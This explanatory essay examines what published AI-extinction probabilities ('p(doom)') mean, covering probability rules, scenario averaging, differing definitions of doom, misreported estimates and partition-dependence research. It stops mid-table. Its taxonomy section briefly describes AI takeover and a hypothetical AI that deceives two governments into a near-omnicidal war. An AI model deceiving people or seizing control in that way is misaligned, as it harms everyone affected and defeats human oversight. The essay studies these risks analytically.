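# Is a single probability for AI outcomes meaningful? How outcome categories and scenarios shape the forecasts

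## What does a single probability for an AI outcome say?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company heads and commentators have published widely varying estimates for years. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from people answering different questions. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone how much comes from each.

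These numbers reached a wide audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, gave no figure but wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models low, GDN Online reported. Hubinger was worried about later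 systems that improve themselves, but did not explain how they would kill anyone.

The data journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a probability of AI extinction "a hunch with a percent sign". The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating one implies evidence and expertise that nobody has. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such figures are reporting a gut feeling, as Scribner notes. The figures can also mean different things to different people. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while outsiders hear a safety warning serious enough to ground an aircraft.

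The term is older and began as a jibe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first in 2009, when he asked in a comment on the web forum LessWrong why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He meant the end of the world from any cause. AI researchers and the "rationalist" community around LessWrong later adopted the term as shorthand for the danger from AI in particular, and it spread widely in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

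### Credences, events and partitions

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Nobody calculated it by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes. Gold makes this point as an accusation, though many forecasters would readily accept the description. They may underrate how the number sounds to the public. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that most of the probabilities ordinary people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from well-understood procedures, so listeners assume that an expert's 20% did too. Whether anyone can have a well-founded credence about an unprecedented catastrophe is a hard question, but people do have credences about one, and we can ask what claim each credence is about before asking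 whether it is well founded.

A probability always refers to an event, a claim about the world that will turn out true or false. "AI kills all humans before September 2036" is an event, but "doom" is not one until somebody specifies what counts as doom and by when.

Suppose a forecaster sorts the possibilities for the rest of this century into three outcomes. Doom means that AI causes an existential catastrophe, bloom means that it leaves people vastly and lastingly better off, and stagnation means that it changes rather little. A list of outcomes is a partition if no two of them can both happen and one of them must. People tend to break the second condition. For example, AI might enrich some countries, wreck others and leave the average person about where they started, which fits none of the three outcomes. The forecaster can repair the list by adding "anything else", or by stretching stagnation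 to cover whatever is neither doom nor bloom. Either repair creates a catch-all category, which makes the list complete. Suppose the forecaster stretches stagnation and assigns credences of 10% to doom, 60% to bloom and 30% to stagnation.

The rule for combining such numbers is the addition rule. If A and B cannot both happen, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

So the forecaster's probability of avoiding doom is 60% + 30% = 90%. Adding probabilities this way works only if the outcomes can't both happen. Scribner reproduces a chart from an expert survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, which puts the likelihood of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from cyberattacks and weapons. Adding these to get 42.5% could count some cases twice, because a dangerously capable AI might cause harm through a cyberattack. A forecaster who held both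 figures could consistently put the chance of at least one of the two harms anywhere from 21.5%, if the second occurs only when the first does, to 42.5%, if they never occur together.

Now divide doom more finely. Say the forecaster gives 4% to human extinction and 6% to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects in which people survive. The two cannot both be the final outcome, so the addition rule gives 4% + 6% = 10%, the same as before. Split extinction again, by cause or by decade, and the pieces still have to add up to 4%. In general, if doom consists of the non-overlapping outcomes D₁, D₂, …, Dₖ, then

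P(doom) = P(D₁) + P(D₂) + … + P(Dₖ),

however large k is and wherever the forecaster draws the lines. The same goes for cuts made elsewhere: dividing bloom into five kinds of bloom does nothing to doom.

This holds for a coherent forecaster, one whose credences obey the rules of probability. There is an old betting argument that everyone has reason to be coherent. If a ticket pays £100 if bloom arrives by 2100, a forecaster at 60% would buy or sell it for £60. The same forecaster might also think £25 fair for a ticket on bloom arriving by 2050 and £40 fair for a ticket on its arriving between 2050 and 2100. Someone could then sell the forecaster the two smaller tickets for £65 and buy the large one for £60. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the forecaster loses £5. Anyone who notices that the prices of the smaller tickets don't add up to the price of the large one can exploit the error.

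A coherent person's p(doom) stays the same however they divide possible futures into categories, because the categories are a way of arranging credences they already have. Being free to choose the categories therefore doesn't make p(doom) meaningless.

If someone has no settled credence and takes one from the list of outcomes, their forecast depends on how the list is divided. Offered doom, bloom and stagnation, they might give each a third. If bloom is then split into "bloom for everyone" and "bloom for rich countries", the same method gives doom a quarter, even though nothing about AI has changed. The error comes from giving each outcome an equal share, which psychologists have found people tend to do.

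### Averaging over scenarios

Forecasters also split up the future by what happens on the way to an outcome. A scenario is a described course of events, such as rapid AI progress. The conditional probability of doom given a scenario, P(doom | scenario), is the probability of doom on the assumption that the scenario occurs:

P(doom | scenario) = P(doom and scenario) / P(scenario).

Out of all the credence a person gives to the scenario, in other words, it is the fraction that ends in doom. Multiply both sides by P(scenario), and the chance of getting both the scenario and doom is P(scenario) × P(doom | scenario). If the scenarios form a partition, then every way of reaching doom passes through exactly one of them, and the addition rule yields the law of total probability:

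P(doom) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(doom | scenario).

A single p(doom) is therefore an average of the probabilities of doom conditional on each scenario, weighted by the forecaster's credence in that scenario. Very different conditional probabilities and credences can produce the same p(doom).

Suppose two forecasters consider whether AI progress will be rapid or not. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and puts the chance of doom at 50% if progress is rapid and zero if it isn't. Forecaster B also gives rapid progress a 20% chance, but puts the chance of doom at 10% either way, so the 20% doesn't affect B's overall forecast of doom.

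| | P(rapid) | P(doom \| rapid) | P(doom \| not rapid) | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0% = 10% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 10% = 10% |

Forecasters A and B both give a p(doom) of 10%, but only A's estimate depends on whether progress is rapid. If governments found a way to prevent rapid progress, A's estimate would fall to zero and B's would stay at 10%. If they only cut the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 10%, A's estimate would fall to 5% and B's would still not change.

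A and B would also respond differently to news. If both became certain next year that rapid progress had begun, A's probability would jump to 50% while B's would stay the same. Someone who knew only that they used to agree would not understand why.

A's 0% describes worlds in which progress turns out not to be rapid, for whatever reason. A slowdown forced by governments might carry different risks, since enforcement could start a war or laboratories could continue in secret. The 0% applies to such a policy only if A thinks an imposed slowdown is as safe as one that happens on its own.

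B's risk may also vary more between scenarios than a split by speed suggests. B might think that researchers have an even chance of learning to align very capable AI, with no danger if they succeed and a 20% chance of doom if they fail, and that speed has no bearing on any of this. That gives 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 20% = 10% at any speed. B's risk would then be concentrated too, in the futures where researchers fail, but a table with columns for rapid and slow progress doesn't show this.

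For some purposes, the total probability is enough. If A and B have no say in what happens to AI and only want to know how likely they are to live through it, they are in the same position, and the total is the right number to look at. The total is also enough for some moral calculations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) takes extinction by AI as the outcome and reasons that if mathematicians could cut its probability by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. The calculation is the same whichever scenarios the risk comes from.

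It doesn't specify how anyone would achieve the 0.1% reduction. In A's view, lowering the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 19.8% would be enough, as would lowering the chance of doom if progress is rapid from 50% to 49.5%. In B's view, changing the speed of progress wouldn't contribute at all.

### Three things one number can hide

To interpret someone's 10% forecast, a reader needs to know which event it covers, which categories the person had to choose from, and which scenarios went into the average.

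The detail most often missing from a quoted probability is the event it refers to. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger, who gave the figure of more than 10% in September, had earlier put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The difference doesn't necessarily reflect a change of mind. The September figure covers the death of all humans within ten years. The earlier event is wider, since it includes catastrophes that leave people alive, and it was stated without the ten-year limit. A wider event is at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, so Hubinger could have held both credences at the same time. Hubinger may also have grown more optimistic, but the two numbers aren't enough to tell.

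A forecast's deadline is especially easy to lose. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later gives the deadline for AI destroying us as "by 2030", about six years earlier. That is a big difference for this type of forecast. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites AIRO, a project in which AI models forecast AI disasters. Their forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

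Differing time frames and conditions also cause confusion. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that some people use "p(doom)" for the chance that AI kills us within five or ten years, some for the chance that it does so within a century or two, and others for the chance that, if someone builds superintelligence, we die shortly afterwards. Forecaster A could honestly answer 10% or 50%, depending on whether the question assumed rapid progress. The meaning of "doom" also varies, from literal extinction to a loss of human control over society.

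The categories offered to a forecaster are easier to overlook, because they make no difference if the forecaster is coherent and the categories cover every outcome without overlapping. But experiments have shown that people's answers shift with the list they are given, and a list that leaves out an outcome distorts even a coherent person's answer. For example, the forecaster with 10% on doom, 60% on bloom and 30% on stagnation might get a questionnaire that offers only doom and bloom and requires the answers to add up to 100%. The natural way to comply is to assume that one of the two will happen, which raises doom to 10/70, or about 14%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing and made no mistake. Hubinger chose the event freely, but people who answer surveys usually work with categories that somebody else drew up.

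The scenarios can stay hidden even when the event and the categories are clear, as they were with A and B. Harford gives an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning. Planners at a large mainframe maker had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had given little thought to what sort of machine would supply it. Even if their total had been exactly right, the company would still have been in trouble, because it sold mainframes and much of the demand was going to laptops and game consoles.

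Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, dislikes it when people trade p(doom)s for a similar reason. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he would rather they told each other the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Forecaster A would say that policy is to stop rapid progress, while B would say that slowing down is irrelevant and that everything depends on whether researchers solve alignment.

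## Which outcomes count as doom?

To put a probability on doom, a forecaster has to specify what would have to happen, by when, how much of it AI must cause, and what the forecast assumes. People who quote a p(doom) often leave two or three of these unspecified. For some of these choices, one definition includes every outcome that another does, so its probability must be at least as high.

### Counting deaths and counting losses

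The strictest definition in common use is literal extinction, with nobody left alive. AIRO, the dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters, sets a much lower bar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe there as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. Anything that kills everyone also kills most people, and anything that kills most people kills at least a tenth of them, so

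P(everyone dies) ≤ P(most people die) ≤ P(at least 10% of people die).

Other definitions count permanent losses to humanity, whether or not anyone dies. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but never regain control of their future, perhaps because AI systems hold all the power and nobody can switch them off. Existential catastrophe covers both this and extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the subject, counts only risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. Under that definition, the probability depends partly on a value judgement. Two people could agree on the chance that AI ends up ruling over comfortable, powerless humans and still report different p(doom)s, because only one of them thinks such a life is about as bad as extinction.

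The widest definition in use is the loss of most of the future's value, for whatever reason. It gives a second ordering:

P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe) ≤ P(loss of most of the future's value).

Both orderings hold only if the deadline and the role of AI stay the same throughout, and both have exceptions. Humanity could die out because people stop having children, which would be extinction without any killing. Someone who thinks that AI successors could lead wonderful lives may deny that human extinction would lose most of the future's value.

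A forecaster can, without contradiction, think either a catastrophe defined by its death toll or one defined by permanent loss is more likely, because each definition covers outcomes the other excludes. If an engineered pandemic killed a billion people and civilization then recovered, it would meet AIRO's definition but would not be an "existential catastrophe". Only the second definition would cover a permanent AI takeover that killed no one.

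Permanence is also hard to judge, even after the fact. If AI kept a single immortal dictator in power, humanity might still recover its prospects if the dictator softened over several thousand years, but nobody knows enough about psychology to predict whether that could happen.

A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but survey answers don't always follow this rule. In the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a poll of AI researchers, the median was 5% for a broad outcome and 10% for a narrower one inside it.

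### Deadlines, causes and conditions

A later deadline can only raise the probability, because an event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Dropping the requirement that AI be the cause can only raise it too. The launch figures for AIRO show how much these two choices can matter. They are medians of forecasts that four AI models made on September 10, 2026, and the event in every cell is the death of at least 10% of humanity.

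| Deadline | AI is the proximate cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The largest figure is about 40 times the smallest, although the same models produced both on the same day. The models differed from each other much less, with forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, a factor of five. A few months earlier, human experts on LEAP, the institute's survey panel, gave lower numbers but ranked the two outcomes in the same order, with 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for one from any cause.

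"Caused by AI" also needs a definition. AIRO counts a catastrophe only if AI was the proximate, or roughly direct, cause. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a looser test, covering human extinction in which AI "plays a significant role". If two countries fought a nuclear war over access to AI chips, AI would have played a significant role, but the bombs would have been the direct cause of the deaths.

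Some forecasts also assume that advanced AI gets built. If doom from AI can't happen without it, the probability of doom under that assumption is always at least as high as the overall p(doom). For example, someone who gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and doom a 40% chance if it does, has an overall p(doom) of 20%.

Assuming that nobody adopts new safeguards usually raises the probability of doom as well, but it doesn't have to, because the effect depends on the forecaster's opinion of safeguards. Someone who expected regulation to drive AI research into secret military programmes might give a lower probability for a world without regulation.

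### Christiano's several answers

Paul Christiano, who once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave two figures in a 2023 podcast interview. Fortune (2023) quotes him as putting the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at up to 50-50, and the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10% to 20%. Some listeners misread the numbers, so Christiano published a fuller list, in which "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

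| Event | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over. 7%: those systems don't, but smarter AI that they build does |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: takeover. 9%: extinction without a takeover. 15%: other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

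The rows don't sum to the total because takeover and mass death overlap. The first two rows both include the 11% chance that a takeover kills most people, so the chance of takeover, mass death or both is 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%. Adding the 15% for dystopias, unwise commitments and similar outcomes gives 46%.

In 2023, Christiano could truthfully have given his p(doom) as 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcomes counted as doom. An interviewer could accurately have quoted the 11%, his probability of an AI takeover that kills most people, to reassure the public, or the 46% to frighten them.

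Even this list has no figure for literal extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. He described the 9% once as the chance of most humans dying and once as the chance of extinction. When readers asked, he admitted that this was imprecise and said he had assumed the two were about equally likely if AI didn't take over. He also warned that his numbers had only half a significant figure, and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days without having learned anything new.

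Christiano's estimates account for people's efforts to prevent disaster. When a reader asked what would happen without those efforts, he put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50%, up from 15%. But he doubted that the question was fully coherent, because AI companies take some precautions just to make a product that works, and it is hard to say which of those to exclude.

We can't work out one person's probability for a narrow outcome from another person's probability for a broad one. In Christiano's list, most humans die early in at most 20/46, or about 43%, of the futures that go irreversibly wrong. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has put p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so early extinction makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). Buterin considers doom much less likely than Christiano does, but seems to expect it to be much deadlier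 and faster if it comes.

### How the event changes in retelling

Christiano wrote his definitions down. Most probability estimates first appear in a remark on stage or a post on X, and other people then describe them.

At an Axios event on September 17, 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". In the reported remarks, he didn't give a deadline or mention extinction. Journalists supplied different meanings. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took Amodei to mean a wider group of disasters, including threats to "societal systems" and badly misused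 AI.

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei "has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades". It linked to the Axios article, which does not quote Amodei as saying either "human extinction" or "the next few decades". The institute compared this 25% with the LEAP experts' 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, as evidence that forecasts "vary wildly". Forecasts may well vary wildly, but these two numbers are poor evidence of it. If AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 in 8% of the futures that Amodei would call really, really bad, then his estimate matches the experts' exactly, since 8% of 25% is 2%.

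Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a middling future in which AI does some good and some harm.

Hubinger's post was more exact, specifying an event (AI kills all humans), a probability (more than 10%) and a deadline ("within the next decade", so by September 2036). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces it in full. The Coxon post that prompted Hubinger's gave an earlier deadline, "by the end of the decade", and no probability. Within two days, people had merged the two statements. The headline of *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attaches Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and deadline, although the article reports both statements correctly. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline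 and "within the next decade" in the text. Shendruk's "by 2030" is the same mistake.

The merged claim is much stronger than anything either researcher wrote. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years implies a little over 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies about 22% over the ten years. Hubinger was worried about future systems rather than today's, so less of the risk should fall in the early years, and the chance by the end of 2030 should be lower than the constant-risk estimate.

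Other reporters added a condition. Maxwell's opening summary describes AI killing everyone "without proper safeguards", and Thairath Online's *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026) describes it doing so "if development continues without controls". Hubinger's post contains no such condition. As written, it puts the risk above 10% even after accounting for the safeguards people are likely to adopt, which is more pessimistic than thinking AI would be dangerous if nobody took precautions.

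In the same week, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he said could kill most people. Semafor covered the announcement in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But loss of control doesn't necessarily mean extinction, and Christiano's 2023 list gave half of its takeover probability to takeovers that don't kill most people within ten years. His announcement also gave figures of 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which readers who saw them under that headline would probably have taken for the probability of human extinction.

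### Dividing up the whole range

A doom probability divides possible futures into two groups. *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 piece by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, divides them into five. In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls. The other four worlds differ in whether civilization continues in a form we would recognise and whether the result is good or bad. Civilization remains recognisable in Futurama, where AI is a powerful and mostly beneficial tool, and in AI-Dystopia, where AI serves surveillance and entrenched inequality. The unrecognisable worlds are Singularia, a utopia that superhuman AI provides, and Paperclipalypse, where AI wipes out humanity.

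Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities, but suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AI-Fizzle, 40% to Futurama, 20% to AI-Dystopia, 10% to Singularia and 10% to Paperclipalypse. Their p(doom) is 10% if only Paperclipalypse counts as doom, and 30% if AI-Dystopia counts too. Reporting all five numbers makes it unnecessary to agree on a definition of doom. The worlds aren't a true partition, however, because Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases and allowed that the real future might mix them or move from one to another. A forecaster who wants probabilities that sum to 100% therefore needs a catch-all category or a rule for the mixtures.

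*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch and the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, classifies only the worst outcomes, those in which all or almost all humans are killed. Unlike extinction, omnicide includes cases where a few people survive, but it excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, they class the omnicide as unintentional. In their example, robots take over the economy and then politics, farmland earns more from solar panels than from crops, and most people starve. If somebody did intend to kill, they classify the case by whether the intention belonged to states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. The killer need not have meant to kill everyone. A war that escalates out of control counts as intentional, just as the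 law can treat a bystander's death as murder when the killer was aiming at someone else.

Every omnicide fits at least one of the five categories, but some fit several. Critch and Tsimerman therefore put each scenario in the earliest category that fits, in the order just given, so that each omnicide is counted exactly once. Suppose an AI that wants humans gone tricks two governments into a war that kills nearly everyone. The governments meant to kill, and states come before AI on the list, so this counts as omnicide by states. If the order were reversed, it would count as omnicide by AI. Changing the order would therefore change a forecaster's probability for "AI kills us on purpose", but not the total probability of omnicide.

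Critch and Tsimerman don't attach probabilities to their scheme. They want to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they think each path needs its own preventive measures. For example, a treaty on automated weapons might stop the drone war in their scenario about states but do nothing for the people who starve in their robot economy scenario.

None of this distinguishes among the outcomes that count as "not doom", which range from a slightly richer version of today to the best achievable future. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the value of the future depends both on whether we survive and on how well things go if we do, and that we could easily survive and still miss most of what was possible. A future without poverty, war or disease might still fall far short if, for example, people created vast numbers of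 digital minds and treated them badly.

A p(doom) does not measure how good the futures without doom would be, though improving them could add more expected value than removing the risk. Suppose a forecaster has a p(doom) of 10% and thinks that a future without doom would, on average, achieve 20% of the value it could. If doom is worth nothing, the expected value is 0.9 × 20% = 18% of the best possible. Removing all risk of doom would raise this to 20%. Leaving the risk unchanged and doubling the value of the futures without doom would raise it to 36%, a gain nine times as large.

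Under the widest definition, which counts the loss of most of the future's value as doom, the same forecaster's p(doom) would be 100% if every future in which humanity survives achieved exactly 20% of its potential value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on the best futures being enormously better than merely pleasant ones. Many people will reject that premise, which is a contested ethical claim that no forecast can settle. If a free and prosperous world already achieves most of the possible value, then avoiding catastrophe secures nearly all of it, and dividing outcomes into doom and not-doom loses little.

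### Is the term hopelessly vague?

Some critics within the AI safety community want to drop the term p(doom) because they think its many definitions make it hopelessly vague. One critic cites people who expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but give a p(doom) of about zero, because the AI would keep a few thousand humans alive for science. Other people leave a slow loss of human control out of their estimates because it would take longer than the five or ten years they have in mind.

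You can define p(doom) in one sentence, for example as the chance that everyone dies within a generation of the arrival of superintelligence, leaving other bad outcomes aside. Gowers does roughly this in a parenthesis. Dropping the number doesn't make people any clearer. "I'm worried about AI risk" leaves open everything that "my p(doom) is 50%" does, and also how worried the speaker is.

The critics have a good answer to this. "I'm worried" is obviously vague, but a percentage sounds exact, so two people can compare theirs without noticing that they are talking about different events. A definition prevents this confusion only while it stays with the number. Hubinger stated the event and the deadline in two short sentences, and they were still separated within two days.

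I don't think this shows that the numbers are useless, and the size of the disagreement matters here.

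## Why do the categories on offer change the probabilities people give?

A coherent forecaster gives doom the same probability however the other outcomes are listed. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do this and found that they generally don't. The experiments were about cars that won't start, causes of death, the weather and stock indices rather than AI, so applying the findings to p(doom) means assuming they carry over.

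### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each group of causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree for a car that fails to start and asked what share of failures belonged on each branch. The full tree had seven branches, the last labelled "all other problems". People who saw it put 39% of failures on three branches (the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism) and 8% on "all other problems".

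Another group saw the tree without those three branches. Nothing about cars had changed, so this group should have put about 39% + 8% = 47% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and gave the other 33 or so percentage points to the branches still shown. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports that the list affected experts as well as novices.

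The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and they don't think of causes nobody has mentioned. If a list of AI disasters includes a takeover and an engineered pandemic but leaves war under "other", respondents will probably give war too low a probability, even those who would call it a serious risk if reminded of it.

The study also found that people considered a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two branches.

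### Unpacking and support

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. When someone weighs a hypothesis A against its alternative B,

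P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a forecaster's support is 1 for "doom" and 9 for "no doom". The forecaster's probability of doom is then 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

Unpacking doom means replacing the single word with "an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic, a war fought with AI weapons or some other AI catastrophe". The event is the same, but its support usually grows. The list may remind the forecaster of possibilities they had overlooked, and naming a possibility they had already considered gives it more weight. If support rises from 1 to 1.5, the probability of doom rises to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the probability of doom. If "bloom or stagnation" has a support of 12 where "no doom" had 9, the probability falls to 1/13, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler found both effects in experiments.

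One of their experiments asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when the researchers divided them into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes. More than nine in ten American deaths actually have natural causes, so unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths but less accurate for unnatural ones. We can't assume that a more detailed question produces a more accurate answer.

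The formula also implies that a person's probabilities for A and for B add up to 100%, because the two fractions have the same denominator. Someone who gives doom 10% and no doom 90% passes the most obvious test of coherence, but might still have given doom 14% if the question had spelled out what doom includes. P(doom) is the probability of a single event, and Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts such probabilities more than estimates of frequency, such as how many deaths in a hundred have a given cause.

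Unpacking an event can also lower its judged probability if the examples are poor, as Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004. Someone who hears "disease" already thinks of heart disease and cancer, so naming those two adds little. Naming pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis "or any other disease" draws attention to causes that kill fewer people, and the judged probability of dying from disease falls, although the phrase covers the same deaths. The original version of support theory can't account for this, because under it spelling out an event can only add support or leave it unchanged. A question about doom that gave swarms of tiny robots and a rogue paperclip factory as examples might well get lower answers than one that gave no examples.

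### The pull toward equal shares

Forgetting can't explain the whole effect, because categories change people's answers even when there is nothing to forget. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start with an ignorance prior, which gives each of the n categories a probability of 1/n, and then adjust too little for what they know.

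In one test, Fox and Clemen asked people for the probability that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top the *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Spelling this out as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school", still as a single item, did not raise the answers, presumably because people would already have thought of those schools. When the researchers made each school a separate item with its own probability, the total rose significantly, so the number of items made the difference.

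Wording alone can change how many categories a question suggests. For a 2003 paper, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which sounds like a question with two answers, yes and no. They asked others for the probability that the week's highest temperature would come on Sunday, which brings seven days to mind. The median answer was 30% for the first wording and 15%, or about one in seven, for the second.

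The original experiments had only 20 to 53 people judging probabilities under each wording. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated most of them with 603 Americans, following a plan published in advance. The table gives median answers, with the two-category wording first in each pair.

| Question | Equal shares suggested | Original | Replication |
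|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 1/2 or 1/7 | 30% or 15% | 24% or 15% |
| A weather question covering five of seven possibilities | 1/2 or 5/7 | 69% or 71% | 60% or 71% |
| Will this applicant get the job? | 1/2 or 1/10 | 40% or 23% | 70% or 50% |

In the weather question in the second row, the wording with more categories should raise the answer, and it did, so people weren't simply giving lower numbers to longer-sounding questions. In the job question, people had read part of a letter recommending the applicant, so wording can matter even when people have some relevant evidence.

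Most of the effects were smaller in the replication. A question about one of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index gave medians of 10% and 5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The original paper also found that wording changed people's choices, with 23% choosing a risky bet under the two-category wording and 11% under the other. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, with no sign of an effect. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as mixed. A small change in wording seems to affect the probabilities people state more reliably than the choices they make.

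Changing the list of categories has a stronger effect than changing the wording. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a study in which Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how large the society would be in five years. These members study how to make decisions under uncertainty, and their profession includes teaching others to assess probabilities. Half of them received five ranges, of which only the top one was above 1,000 members. The other half received five ranges, of which four were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

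### A simple mixing model

We can describe this pull with a weighted average. Let a be the weight that a person gives to equal shares, and let their considered belief be the probability they would report if the list had no influence on them. Then

stated probability = a × (1/n) + (1 − a) × considered belief.

Researchers have used models of this type to estimate and correct the bias. The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) combines a person's support for an event with an equal-shares prior. The model in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) also includes the influence of a person's answers to earlier questions, which matters in long online surveys.

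For illustration, a forecaster might have a considered belief in doom of 5% and give a weight of a = 0.3 to an equal split across the categories. The considered belief contributes 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% to the stated probability, whatever the categories are. The list adds 0.3 times doom's equal share, which is 1/n if doom is one of n categories and k/n if it takes up k of them.

| List | Equal share for doom | Stated probability of doom |
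|---|---|---|
| Doom and one other category | 1/2 | 15% + 3.5% = 18.5% |
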